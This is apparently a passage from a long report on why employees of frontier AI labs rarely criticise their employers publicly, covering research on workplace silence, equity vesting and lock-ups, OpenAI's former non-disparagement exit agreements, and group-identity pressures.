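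*Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's short version of an article they published in 2000, offers a theory of how a whole organisation falls silent. In their account, managers find criticism threatening, especially from people below them. Many also assume, without saying so, that employees are selfish, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. They therefore seldom ask for criticism and react badly when they get it. Employees discuss these reactions among themselves, conclude that speaking up is dangerous or useless, and stay quiet, which managers take for agreement.

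Employees can wrongly conclude that speaking up is risky, because they rely on second-hand stories. Morrison and Milliken give the example of someone who dissents and soon afterwards misses a promotion. Colleagues may assume that the dissent was the reason, and the story spreads.

Suppose a lab promotes three in ten researchers each year and managers ignore what anyone has said in public. If ten researchers speak publicly, about seven will still miss promotion. Their colleagues will hear seven stories that look like punishment, while nobody remarks on the three promotions. Stories like these may explain the vague fear that the former OpenAI and DeepMind employee described. But the fear is sometimes justified, and an employee who wants to check would need to know what happened to everyone who spoke, including those who did well.

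The theory predicts that shared beliefs will form fastest where people resemble one another, stay a long time and depend on one another's work. Lab researchers often have similar training and work closely together. News also spreads between labs, as the DeepMind researcher's remarks about OpenAI showed. Courage can spread the same way, as it did after Coxon's resignation. If Hubinger and Marks keep their jobs, that will also teach their colleagues something about the risk of speaking up.

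The rest of the theory fits frontier labs less neatly. Their leaders often talk about catastrophe themselves, so they don't mind an engineer mentioning extinction, but they might mind her saying that her own lab has cut its tests in half. Managers who enjoy debating catastrophe can still dislike hearing that they are making it more likely, and an outsider could mistake the debate for openness to criticism.

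*Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Treviño, 2010) found that leaders two to five levels above an employee, as well as the employee's own boss, affected whether the employee spoke up. The study drew on interviews with 89 people in four units of a large high-tech company. The units were chosen because staff in some had reported speaking up much more than staff in others. Ruth's manager might welcome every objection, but Ruth will still notice if the head of research rolls his eyes.

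### Unspoken rules about speaking

Employees can also start a job with beliefs about speaking up that don't come from their current managers. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, examined these beliefs in four studies. They began with interviews at a large corporation and later used a survey to test whether the results applied more widely. People took the beliefs for granted and withheld even suggestions that would have helped the company.

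Another of the reader's notes, From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five such beliefs, which helped to explain silence beyond what other factors could. In plain words, and with lab examples added, they are:

- **The boss will take it personally.** Ruth's manager designed the release schedule, so criticising the schedule feels like criticising him.
- **You need solid data or a solution.** An engineer who only has a bad feeling about a model should keep it to herself.
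- **Don't go over the boss's head.** She should not write to the board before her own manager has had a chance to respond.
- **Don't embarrass the boss.** She should not raise the problem in front of his superiors.
- **Speaking up will hurt your career.** Even a helpful suggestion may count against her at the next review.

A public statement about one's own lab breaks several of these rules. It bypasses every manager in the company and embarrasses them in front of customers, investors and governments. An employee who finds it hard to contradict her boss in a meeting of eight people will probably find it much harder to contradict the chief executive in a newspaper. This is an inference, because Detert and Edmondson studied speaking inside organisations, but it follows closely from the rules.

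The demand for data may be the greatest obstacle for someone worried about catastrophe. There are no statistics on how often superintelligent AI causes human extinction. A researcher can measure whether a model deceives its users in a test, but has to judge what the result implies about extinction. Solutions are no easier to find. If employees spoke only when they had proof or a solution, almost none of them could speak about the largest risk. A sensible standard would be for employees who warn the public to say what they have seen, what they infer from it and how sure they are.

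### Resignation, fear and protecting others

People who stay silent at work can have very different reasons. *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (Van Dyne, Ang and Botero, 2003) divided silence into three types by motive. Acquiescent silence comes from resignation, defensive silence from fear and prosocial silence from a wish to protect other people or the organisation. Later researchers added opportunistic silence, in which someone withholds information for personal gain. Knoll et al. (2021) developed a questionnaire covering all four motives and tested it in 21 languages on 8,222 people in 33 countries.

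| Motive | What a lab employee might think | What might persuade them to speak |
|---|---|---|
| **Resignation** | Nothing I say will slow the race | A complaint that visibly changed a decision |
| **Fear** | They will take me off the project | A colleague who speaks and keeps the same job |
| **Protecting others** | Managers will blame my whole team | Agreement from the team |
| **Self-interest** | If I mention the flaw, we will miss the date for our bonus | A bonus that does not depend on the date |

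Coxon's fatalistic colleagues sound resigned, the former OpenAI and DeepMind employee was afraid, and the DeepMind researcher was partly protecting the rest of the safety team. Unvested shares can add a financial motive to any of these.

A person's reason for staying silent determines what would help them speak up. A promise not to punish anyone would do a lot for an engineer who fears punishment, but almost nothing for one who thinks speaking up is futile. Telling a team leader that she has nothing to fear won't help either if she is staying silent to protect her team.

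Outsiders cannot easily tell these motives apart. Van Dyne and colleagues predicted, but did not show, that observers misread the motives for silence more often than those for voice, because silence gives them less evidence. If they are right, this is a problem for the two writers who in 2025 urged people to be sceptical of lab employees who keep quiet. A silent researcher may be protecting her salary, as a critic might assume, but she may also be persuading her managers to delay a release, so it would be fairer to ask her first.

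Culture seems to affect some motives for silence more than others. Morrison's later review describes a 33-country study in which people in societies that readily accept hierarchy reported more silence out of resignation and more protective silence, but not more silence out of fear. Frontier labs recruit from all over the world, so colleagues who stay quiet in the same meeting may have different reasons.

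### Speaking and staying silent at the same time

How much employees speak up is only weakly related to how much they withhold, so someone who often raises concerns may also withhold others. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis that put the correlation at −0.15, where −1 would make the two perfect opposites. Differences in how much people speak up therefore account for only about 2% of the differences in how much they hold back.

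A lab that counts suggestions could therefore consider Ruth one of its most outspoken employees even if she never says she thinks the next release is dangerous. Adding more channels doesn't necessarily solve this. Morrison's later review cites evidence that employees with better access to suggestion boxes and similar schemes used them for helpful ideas but were careful about anything that might disturb group harmony.

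Lainidi and colleagues combined 84 studies, with 34,975 participants, on how silence and voice relate to burnout, which is exhaustion and detachment caused by prolonged stress at work. Employees who withheld more were more burnt out (a correlation of 0.43), while speaking up had a weaker link to lower burnout (−0.28). *When Is Silence Golden?* (Hao, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier and larger analysis of silence alone, covered 63,134 employees and also linked silence to leaders' behaviour and employees' dispositions.

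All 84 studies were correlational, so the burnout figures don't show whether silence wears people out. Exhausted people may lack the energy to argue, or a bad manager could cause both silence and exhaustion. The reviewers rated 65 of the studies as fair, 19 as poor and none as good. The correlation between silence and exhaustion was stronger in the poor studies than in the fair ones, which suggests that better research might find a weaker correlation.

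If silence does contribute to burnout, though, waiting for a decisive moment would have another drawback. Ruth might keep her job and influence for three years and then be too tired to use them. The evidence is weakest for people like her who keep quiet to protect something. Only five studies examined how protective silence relates to exhaustion, and their results varied so much that the true link could be strong or nonexistent.

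Distress may affect why people stay silent. Dalhousie University's *Silence speaks volumes* (2024) reports a survey of 136 employees over four weeks. Depression was associated with staying silent because speaking up seemed pointless, and anxiety with staying silent because it seemed dangerous. The people at a lab who are most worried about AI could therefore be among the least able to say so. The Dalhousie researchers suggest that managers may help by accepting or supporting what employees tell them, since this contradicts both beliefs.

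### Whistleblowers and technology workers

Research on whistleblowing is more relevant to public voice because it includes people who take a complaint outside their organization. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 26 samples with 18,781 people to find what predicts whether employees report wrongdoing and whether they face retaliation for it. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were better at predicting whether people said they would report than whether they actually did. Retaliation depended more on the circumstances of the report than on who made it.

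Because people don't always do what they intend to, a poll in which lab employees say they would speak up if they saw something terrible may not predict what they would do. Many would be sincere, but they would be answering without having to consider a manager they like, shares that are about to vest, or their own doubt about whether what they saw was really terrible. The same caution applies to the answers of the students who imagined an unreasonable supervisor.

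A whistleblower can usually name the rule her employer has broken, as an accountant can when she discovers fraud. But a researcher who thinks her lab is racing towards catastrophe may be objecting to something legal and in line with the company's published plans. She is objecting to a policy, and colleagues can reasonably disagree with her. That makes it harder for her to claim whistleblower protection, but it can also make speaking easier, because she can criticise the policy without accusing anyone of a crime or revealing a secret.

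Software workers' ethical concerns often go beyond lawbreaking too. *It's about power* (Widder et al., 2023) gathered concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees across five continents. These concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist, and included military work, privacy, advertising and surveillance. Even engineers in a fairly strong position often lacked the power to resolve their concerns. Their own insecure circumstances and their employers' incentives limited what they could do.

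These engineers easily recognised problems but lacked a way to get them fixed, so training them to spot ethical issues would not have helped much. The researchers concluded that technology workers need to build collective power. The OpenAI staff's joint letter of 2023 showed what such power can do. However, most of the people in the study didn't work on frontier AI, and the sample is too small to show how common such concerns are in the industry.

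### From managers to the public

Employees in most of these studies withheld concerns about ordinary problems from their bosses. Morrison's later review, which covers 158 papers, excludes whistleblowing to outsiders from its definition of voice. Some of the findings should still hold when employees would be warning the public about a possible catastrophe, but others could change or even reverse.

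The fear of labels and damaged relationships probably carries over best to speaking publicly. An employee still has to work with the same colleagues afterward, and they may resent a newspaper interview more than a memo. Employees should also learn from one another's experience, since public statements and their consequences are easier to see than private complaints. One well-known dismissal could silence hundreds of people, and the later promotion of a researcher who spoke out could encourage as many.

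Resignation to being ignored is a less reliable predictor of public silence. An employee who concludes that her boss will never listen has a reason to stop writing memos, but also a reason to try someone else, such as legislators, who might act on what her boss ignored. Losing hope in internal voice can therefore push people towards public voice, unless they have also given up on governments, as Coxon's colleagues may have.

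Support from a boss generally makes it easier to raise a problem internally, but it can also make a public complaint feel like a betrayal. One interviewee in the 2003 study would not go above her boss because "I really do like him", and she thought he would feel she was snitching on him. At a lab where leaders are friendly, listen carefully and share the fear of catastrophe, employees might speak freely internally but rarely in public. At a hostile lab, the few people brave enough to object might say little internally and speak more freely in public.

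Even the belief that everyone could die may not outweigh these reasons for silence. Speaking up is certain to make lunch awkward tomorrow, while the catastrophe is uncertain and one statement is unlikely to prevent it. The man who said nothing about his colleague's job had also thought he was under a moral imperative. People can believe that an issue matters enormously and still doubt that speaking up will make a difference.

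An anonymous survey of lab staff could test these guesses. It would need to ask separately about concerns raised with managers and concerns raised in public, and to ask what people did in the past year rather than what they would do in a crisis. It should also ask people who kept quiet why they did, because a promise of protection could change a great deal if most were afraid but would change little if most thought speaking up was pointless.

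## How equity and exit agreements raise the cost of speaking

Frontier labs pay their staff partly in shares, so a researcher deciding whether to speak publicly may have a lot of money at stake. If she resigns, she loses her unvested shares (those promised to her but not yet earned), whatever she says afterwards. Vested shares are already hers, but her contract may let the company cancel them if she criticises it, even years after leaving. Criticism might also lower the share price, which would cost her and her colleagues money whether or not she leaves.

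### How shares vest and when staff can sell them

Share grants at American technology companies commonly vest over four years. The first 25% usually vests after one year (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). An employee who leaves during that first year, called the cliff, gets no shares.

Competition for staff has shortened the wait before equity starts to vest. OpenAI cut its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the cliff, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), which mentions a similar change at xAI. According to Coxon, Anthropic's cliff is six months. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, quotes a report that OpenAI wanted new employees "to take risks without fear of being let go" before they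 had any equity. The company presumably meant risks in their work, but the same fear could stop a new employee from criticising a release.

Vested shares can still be hard to sell. Employees of a private company can't sell on a stock exchange, so they depend mostly on sales that the company arranges, in which investors or the company itself buy shares at a set price. The company decides who may take part, so it can put pressure on former employees without cancelling their shares. When a company lists on an exchange, its staff usually agree to a lock-up, a period in which they can sell only some of their shares or none.

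### One grant at three dates

Suppose Ruth's lab granted her 48,000 shares when she joined, worth $50 each, or $2.4 million in total. They vest at 1,000 a month, with a six-month cliff. The table shows what she would lose by resigning at three dates, and what she would then risk by criticising the lab.

| | Month 4 | Month 24 | Month 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vested shares** | None | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
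| **Unvested shares lost by resigning** | $2.4 million | $1.2 million | None |
| **Vested shares at risk if her contract lets the lab cancel them** | None | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| **Loss on vested shares if criticism lowers the price by 1%** | None | $12,000 | $24,000 |

If the lab can't cancel vested shares, the cost to Ruth of resigning and then criticising it falls every month after the cliff. By month 48 she risks only a small fall in the share price. If the lab can cancel them, resigning and then criticising it puts the full $2.4 million at risk whenever she does it. A cancellation clause therefore most affects the people who have been at a lab longest, who probably know the most about it.

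Ruth would have to work two more years to earn the $1.2 million in unvested equity she gives up at month 24, so she should compare it with what another employer would pay her in that time. A rival lab could offer new shares worth as much, but an independent non-profit such as METR has no shares to offer. Unvested equity therefore discourages her more from joining a safety organisation than from joining a competitor, where she might build the same kind of system.

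Leaving also gets more expensive when the company does well. If Ruth's shares had risen to $200 by month 24, she would give up $4.8 million by resigning. Employers often make further grants during the 48 months, so a real employee may never reach a point when all her equity has vested.

If Ruth speaks and stays, she loses her unvested shares only if the lab fires her. At month 24, a 5% chance of being fired and losing $1.2 million would cost her $60,000 on average. Someone with a mortgage and two children might reasonably worry more about losing the full $1.2 million than about the average loss.

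### What staff have at stake now

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, which valued the company at $1.27 trillion (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*).

EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) used the prospectus to calculate the value of employees' equity. Employees held options (rights to buy shares at a price fixed in advance) on about 1.77 billion shares and restricted stock units (promises of shares) for another 1.03 billion. At $83 a share, these came to $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees. The total is a little too high because it doesn't subtract what option holders must pay for their shares, an average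 of $2.91 each or about $5 billion altogether. It also includes awards that have not yet vested.

Few employees hold close to the $44 million average. Cameron cites estimates that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million each and that up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million, which would put the typical employee much closer to $10 million than to the average. Even small holdings can now make resigning expensive. Someone with 10,000 unvested options at the average price would have given up about $800,000 by resigning on the day of the listing.

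Most of this wealth is still locked up. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*). On those terms, Ruth could sell 2,400 of the 24,000 shares she has at month 24 on the first day and 8,400 after the earnings report, and would have to hold the other 13,200 longer. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists further releases of locked-up shares between 15 December and 2 February, followed by a release of 1.7 billion shares after the annual results.

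OpenAI is not publicly traded. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August 2026 that it would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). Staff have so far sold shares through deals the company arranged. In one deal in late 2024, about 400 current and former employees could sell to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 a share (Goldman, 2024).

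The later sales were much larger. *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial site 金融界, describes a $6.6 billion sale in October 2025 that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. In 2026 the company itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, at a valuation of $852 billion. Including former staff matters because a company that excluded its critics from these sales could leave them with millions of dollars in shares and no easy way to sell.

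Anthropic's staff also had a chance to sell shares early in 2026. According to 金融界, they sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, possibly because they expected a better price after the listing. Those who kept their shares had more money tied to the share price that September, when Coxon resigned and Hubinger and Marks supported him.

### Whether a warning lowers the share price

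A general warning about AI probably costs shareholders little. Anthropic told investors in a filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, so an engineer who repeats this in an interview gives them no new information.

Ordinary trading can also move the price sharply. Anthropic's shares fell from $97.17 to $88.30 on their second day, cutting the average employee's holding by about $4.7 million on paper. MarketWatch pointed to the number of shares coming onto the market. An employee who can tolerate a 9% fall has little reason to stay silent for fear that her interview might lower the price by a fraction of 1%.

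A specific disclosure could do much more damage. If Ruth revealed that her lab had hidden a serious test failure and would have to delay its next model, investors might well sell. The fear of hurting the share price is therefore strongest when speaking publicly would be most useful to legislators. Ruth can't protect herself by selling first, because US law forbids employees of listed companies to trade on important information that investors don't have.

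### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI used the threat of losing vested equity to stop former employees from criticising it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in its governance division, resigned that April because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. OpenAI asked him to sign an exit agreement that included a promise not to criticise it. He refused because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose vested equity worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth.

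On 17 May Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, made the terms public. She wrote that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

Because the agreement was secret, someone who had signed it could not explain why she never commented on OpenAI, and outsiders might take her for a contented former employee. Kokotajlo could talk about the agreement because he had refused to sign it.

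Altman apologised the day after Piper's article. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He also wrote that the provision should never have been in the company's documents, and that he hadn't known about it but should have.

Piper then obtained documents that made this account harder to accept. Hasnain quotes her follow-up, which reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been there since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a termination letter telling people that they had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain" their vested units, OpenAI's form of equity. Altman's signature was on company documents about this equity, dated 10 April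 2023. Business Insider's report on the documents quoted an employment lawyer who had told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

A signature doesn't prove that Altman had read or remembered the clause. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Markov was one of twelve former employees who filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. His time at OpenAI made him better placed than most to judge, but by then he worked at Anthropic, a competitor.

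OpenAI reversed its policy on 23 May. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. The main exception was for agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity, though he could not have known he would when he refused to sign.

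A threat to cancel equity can keep employees quiet without ever being carried out, so the clause could do harm even though Altman may well be right that OpenAI never took anyone's equity. If Ruth had $1.2 million in vested shares and saw a one-in-ten chance that the lab would cancel them after an interview, the interview would cost her $120,000 on average, and she would need to think it would do a lot of good to go ahead.

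Some people spoke publicly after OpenAI released them from the clause. The 2024 open letter, which Kokotajlo helped organise, came out less than two weeks later, and the twelve former employees filed their brief the following year. These are small numbers for a company that had 770 staff in late 2023. Either the clause was not the main reason former employees stayed quiet, or most of them had no serious complaint.

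### Confidentiality after the reversal

OpenAI's staff also had confidentiality agreements, which the company kept in force. A former employee who is not bound by a non-disparagement clause can call the company reckless, but a confidentiality agreement may still stop her from revealing what she saw that made her think so.

The 2024 letter was short on specific accusations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the New York Times article about the letter contained only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo, about whether Microsoft had properly tested a version of GPT-4 before releasing it. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the accusations were so thin. The signatories may also have had little more to reveal, since many of them were worried about the company's direction rather than any single incident. Outsiders can't tell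 which explanation is right, which makes it easier for a company to dismiss the complaint.

### Anthropic's agreements and the terms since 2024

The affair led critics to ask whether Anthropic had similar terms. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on the forum LessWrong in July 2024 that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement clauses to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had been removing them since June because they conflicted with its mission. Anyone who had signed one was free to say so, he added, and Anthropic would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns.

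Severance is money that a company offers to someone who is leaving, often in exchange for promises. If Ruth left Anthropic at month 24 and refused $100,000 in severance to remain free to speak, she would still have her $1.2 million in vested shares. Under OpenAI's old terms, she would have risked losing the $1.2 million she had already earned. The public loses the same information if she accepts either agreement, but she is much freer to refuse the severance.

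Outsiders know about the labs' present terms mainly from promises the labs made in 2024. In May, OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. In October, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities, to promise that any non-disparagement clause it offered would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed.

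Google DeepMind's staff are in a different financial position because they receive shares in its publicly traded parent company, Alphabet, which they can sell once the shares vest. Alphabet's share price depends heavily on search and advertising. Some of DeepMind's British employees have reportedly had contracts that stop them from joining a competitor for up to a year while Google pays them. This restriction does not forbid public criticism.

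Individual contracts remain mostly private, so a researcher can't learn from a public promise what her own contract says. A promise not to enforce a clause is also weaker than deleting it, because later managers could reverse the decision. A researcher considering an interview needs a written release, or at least a lawyer who has read the contract.

### Stock options and whistleblowing

Some research on corporate fraud suggests that managers use equity to keep ordinary staff quiet. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) compared option grants at companies involved in financial misreporting with grants at other companies. According to Human Resources Online's *Shares in return for silence*, the sample covered 784 cases at 663 US companies that faced shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2011. Misreporting usually makes a company look more successful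 than it is, which raises the share price. Employees with options benefit from the higher price and lose if somebody exposes the misreporting.

According to Fortune (2017), companies accused of misreporting granted 14% more options during the alleged misreporting than companies that had not been accused, and cut their grants by 32% once the misreporting ended. Misreporting companies that avoided whistleblowers had granted options averaging 2.44% of their shares, 78% more than the 1.37% average at companies that whistleblowers exposed.

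These results are only suggestive. Companies did not grant the options at random, and a fast-growing company short of cash might both pay its staff in options and be tempted to exaggerate its profits. The sample also excludes misreporting that never came to light, where silence was most complete. In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. In Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School* (2016), Rajgopal himself attributed employees' silence during a scandal at the bank Wells Fargo to a different cause, fear of losing their jobs.

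The findings apply to some complaints at AI labs better than to others. An employee who knows that her lab has hidden a test failure is in much the same position as an accountant who knows that the profits are false, because the share price depends on investors not finding out. The findings apply less well to an employee who thinks the whole AI race is reckless, because investors have already heard that argument and bought the shares anyway. Large equity grants at a lab also don't show that managers want to buy silence, since managers need the same grants to stop rivals from hiring their staff.

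### Whether wealth makes people freer to speak

Equity might also make speaking easier. If Ruth had sold her whole $2.4 million grant, she could live for years without a salary, and a threat to her job would frighten her much less. Someone with $10 million in vested Anthropic shares could sell about $1 million of them, before tax, on the first day of trading. That is enough for most people to resign before finding another job.

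But an employee who still holds vested shares has a reason to care about the price. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* gives arguments on both sides. Owning stock could encourage whistleblowing, because long-term shareholders should want someone to stop a fraud before it grows. Against this, the paper cites Call and colleagues, and a study by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) in which unrestricted stock reduced whistleblowing. On that evidence, owning shares they are free to sell doesn't seem to make people more willing to report wrongdoing.

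Money also removes only the financial reasons for silence. A wealthy researcher may still keep quiet to protect her influence, like the rich officials Thomson described. Conversely, Hubinger and Marks spoke publicly two months before Anthropic listed, when any shares they had would have been hard to sell.

Employees who plan to give their money away may have a different reason to stay silent. Fore reports that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy. An engineer with similar plans might not mind becoming poorer, but she could worry that a lower share price would leave less for the causes she supports. If those causes include AI safety, she might even see her silence as a way to fund it. She would have to believe that her statement would noticeably lower the price, and a general warning probably wouldn't.

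The end of Anthropic's lock-up offers a rough test of how much financial fear keeps its staff quiet. If it matters a lot, more of them should criticise the company publicly as they become able to sell their shares, especially those who have sold a lot. More resignations alone would be weak evidence, because people who have just become rich also leave to start companies or spend time with their families.

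### Forfeited shares as evidence of sincerity

Giving up equity can make a warning more believable, because someone who exaggerated the dangers of AI to raise the company's valuation would want to keep the shares.

Suppose an outsider thinks that half the employees who issue warnings are sincere and half are promoting the company. If 40% of the sincere employees but only 2% of the promoters would give up a large equity grant to speak, an employee who gives one up is about 95% likely to be sincere. One who keeps her shares is about 38% likely to be sincere, down from 50%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how giving up equity can be strong evidence of sincerity, while keeping it is much weaker evidence against it.

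Kokotajlo's refusal was evidence of sincerity, as was Coxon's departure two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although Axios reported that he still had equity in OpenAI. But a person can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief, and Platformer still found the 2024 letter short of detail.

It would also be unwise to believe only employees who make a financial sacrifice, because the sacrifice can be largest when the employee knows least about the lab. In the example of Ruth's grant, she gives up the most by resigning at month 4. By month 48 she has four years of experience at the lab and no unvested shares to give up.

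### The price of exit and the threat to leave

Hirschman expected a heavy penalty for leaving to reduce threats to leave more than it delays departures. Vesting with a cliff can have this effect. If Ruth threatens to resign in month 5, her managers could fire her before the cliff, and she would get nothing. If she says nothing and resigns at the end of month 7, she keeps 7,000 shares worth $350,000. So she has a strong reason not to mention leaving before the cliff, however unhappy she is.

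After the cliff, threatening to leave is safer, but her managers may not believe her. At month 24 they know she would forfeit $1.2 million in unvested shares by joining METR. In the exit, voice and loyalty game, this lowers the value of leaving (E) and may make it negative. An offer from a rival lab that replaced the shares would make her threat credible again.

Vesting differs from the penalties Hirschman had in mind because it follows a timetable. A gang member can't expect the punishment for leaving to shrink each month, but Ruth can work out exactly what she would gain by waiting. At the end of month 5, staying one more month is worth $300,000. Vesting may therefore delay resignations as much as it suppresses threats to resign, particularly just before a cliff. Nobody has measured either effect at the labs.

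Shares can also give employees a reason to threaten to quit. In Platformer's account of the November 2023 crisis, most OpenAI employees preferred the more commercial company that Altman was building, partly because it would make their equity worth millions. Their threat to quit was an attempt to protect that money. Employees who threatened to leave unless the company slowed down would risk their own money and that of every colleague who held shares.

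OpenAI's old exit agreement fits Hirschman's prediction least well. An employee who promised not to criticise the company could leave with her vested shares, so the agreement gave her little reason to delay resigning or to avoid threatening to resign. It did discourage her from pressing her concerns publicly after she left, because she could lose the shares if she refused to make that promise or broke it.

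## How team identity and mission affect public criticism

An employee who has sold all her shares and signed no promises may still find it hard to criticise her lab in public, because she thinks of it as her own. Social identity theory, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues developed in the 1970s, holds that people base part of their identity on the groups they belong to. They feel pride or shame at what those groups do and usually follow their norms. This identification is one source of loyalty in Hirschman's sense. He expected loyalty to make people speak up, but loyalty of this kind doesn't always do so.

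### How belonging can lead to silence

Psychologists measure people's attachment to their employer by asking whether they agree with certain statements. One questionnaire that Dahling and Gutworth used in *Loyal rebels?* (2017) includes "I am glad to be a member of this organization". Another questionnaire measures identity fusion, a stronger attachment, with statements such as "I am one with my organization". An employee who agrees with that statement can't call her lab reckless without also criticising herself.

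People generally accept criticism of their group more readily from a member than from an outsider, but members can lose this advantage by voicing the criticism to outsiders. *Keeping it in-house* (Hornsey, 2005) reported three experiments that compared members who criticised their group to outsiders with members who criticised it only to other members. People felt more negatively towards those who spoke to outsiders, thought worse of their character, and believed they had done the group more damage.

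Moderately attached members agreed less with a critic who had gone outside the group, and felt less friendly towards them. Strongly attached members agreed just as much with a critic who had gone outside as with one who had stayed inside, and felt friendlier towards the one who had gone outside. If the same is true at a lab, Ruth's most devoted colleagues may not be the ones who turn on her after an interview. *Keeping it to ourselves* (Elder, Sutton and Douglas, 2005) also found that people judged critics from inside the group more harshly for addressing outsiders. But *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2021) describes most of the classic studies comparing critics from inside and outside the group as too small to be reliable, so the details are tentative.

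*Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism* (Adelman and Dasgupta, 2018) reports three experiments in which people who felt their group was under threat were no longer more receptive to criticism from members than from outsiders. They became suspicious of the member's motives, although reminding them of the value of free speech helped. At a lab racing a competitor, where unity can seem urgent, colleagues might similarly wonder whether an employee's complaint about testing is meant to help the other side.

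Employees of an AI lab might judge an internal critic even more harshly if she joined a competitor. *How groups react to disloyalty in the context of intergroup competition* (Travaglino, Abrams and colleagues, 2014) reports that people thought worse of defectors from their own group than of defectors from the opposing one. A researcher who moves to a rival lab and then criticises her old employer may therefore persuade few of her former colleagues, even if she is right.

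Public criticism also seems to depend on what outsiders already know. Ashokkumar, Galaif and Swann (2019), in *Tribalism can corrupt*, asked 347 supporters of the two main US parties to imagine holding a responsible position in their party and learning that one of its politicians had committed tax fraud. When nobody else knew, they preferred a private reprimand (an average of 5.03 on a seven-point scale) to public punishment (4.20). When the media had already reported the fraud, support for public punishment rose to 4.77. The increase was concentrated among people who felt fused with their party, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Across the paper's four studies, strongly fused people were willing to consider tampering with evidence.

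Lab employees who behaved like this would condemn a safety failure only after the newspapers had reported it, so the public would hear least from insiders about unreported problems. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a party can protect its reputation by disowning one corrupt politician, while employees can't protect a lab's reputation that way if its leaders decided to cut the safety tests.

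### Why the pull may be stronger at a lab

Many people join a frontier lab partly because they believe in its mission. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh writes that Anthropic selects for altruistic employees and leaders. He had led a team there that built research infrastructure, and he resigned about three months before publishing the letter. He found it deeply unsettling to think that work he was proud of might have made the world worse. An employee who had taken the job only for the salary would have found this easier to admit.

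Selective hiring can also make a disputed opinion look obvious. Suppose 30% of qualified applicants believe that a careful company must stay ahead of its rivals. If a lab hires one in ten of those applicants but one in a hundred of the others, 81% of its new staff will hold this belief. When a researcher there finds that four in five colleagues agree with her, their agreement mostly reflects how the lab hires.

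Friendships with colleagues add to the pressure to stay silent. An employee who spends her weekends with colleagues may know the person who ran the test she wants to criticise, and she could lose her social life as well as her standing at work.

Getting into a lab is also hard, and Hirschman thought that a difficult entry makes members slow to see problems but determined to fix them. In the best-known experiment on difficult entry, the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills (1959) invited 63 college women to join a discussion group about sex. Some first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud, some read milder words, and the rest read nothing. All then listened to the same dull discussion, and the women who had read the obscene material rated it most highly. In 1966 Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson got a similar result using electric shocks.

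Later evidence from a real group gives the theory less support. Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas (2022) followed recruits to an American fraternity through months of hazing and found little sign that it increased solidarity. Job interviews at a lab also differ from hazing, because they are hard in order to test ability rather than to humiliate people. The effort of getting in may make staff fonder of a lab, but these studies don't show that it keeps them from criticising the lab in public.

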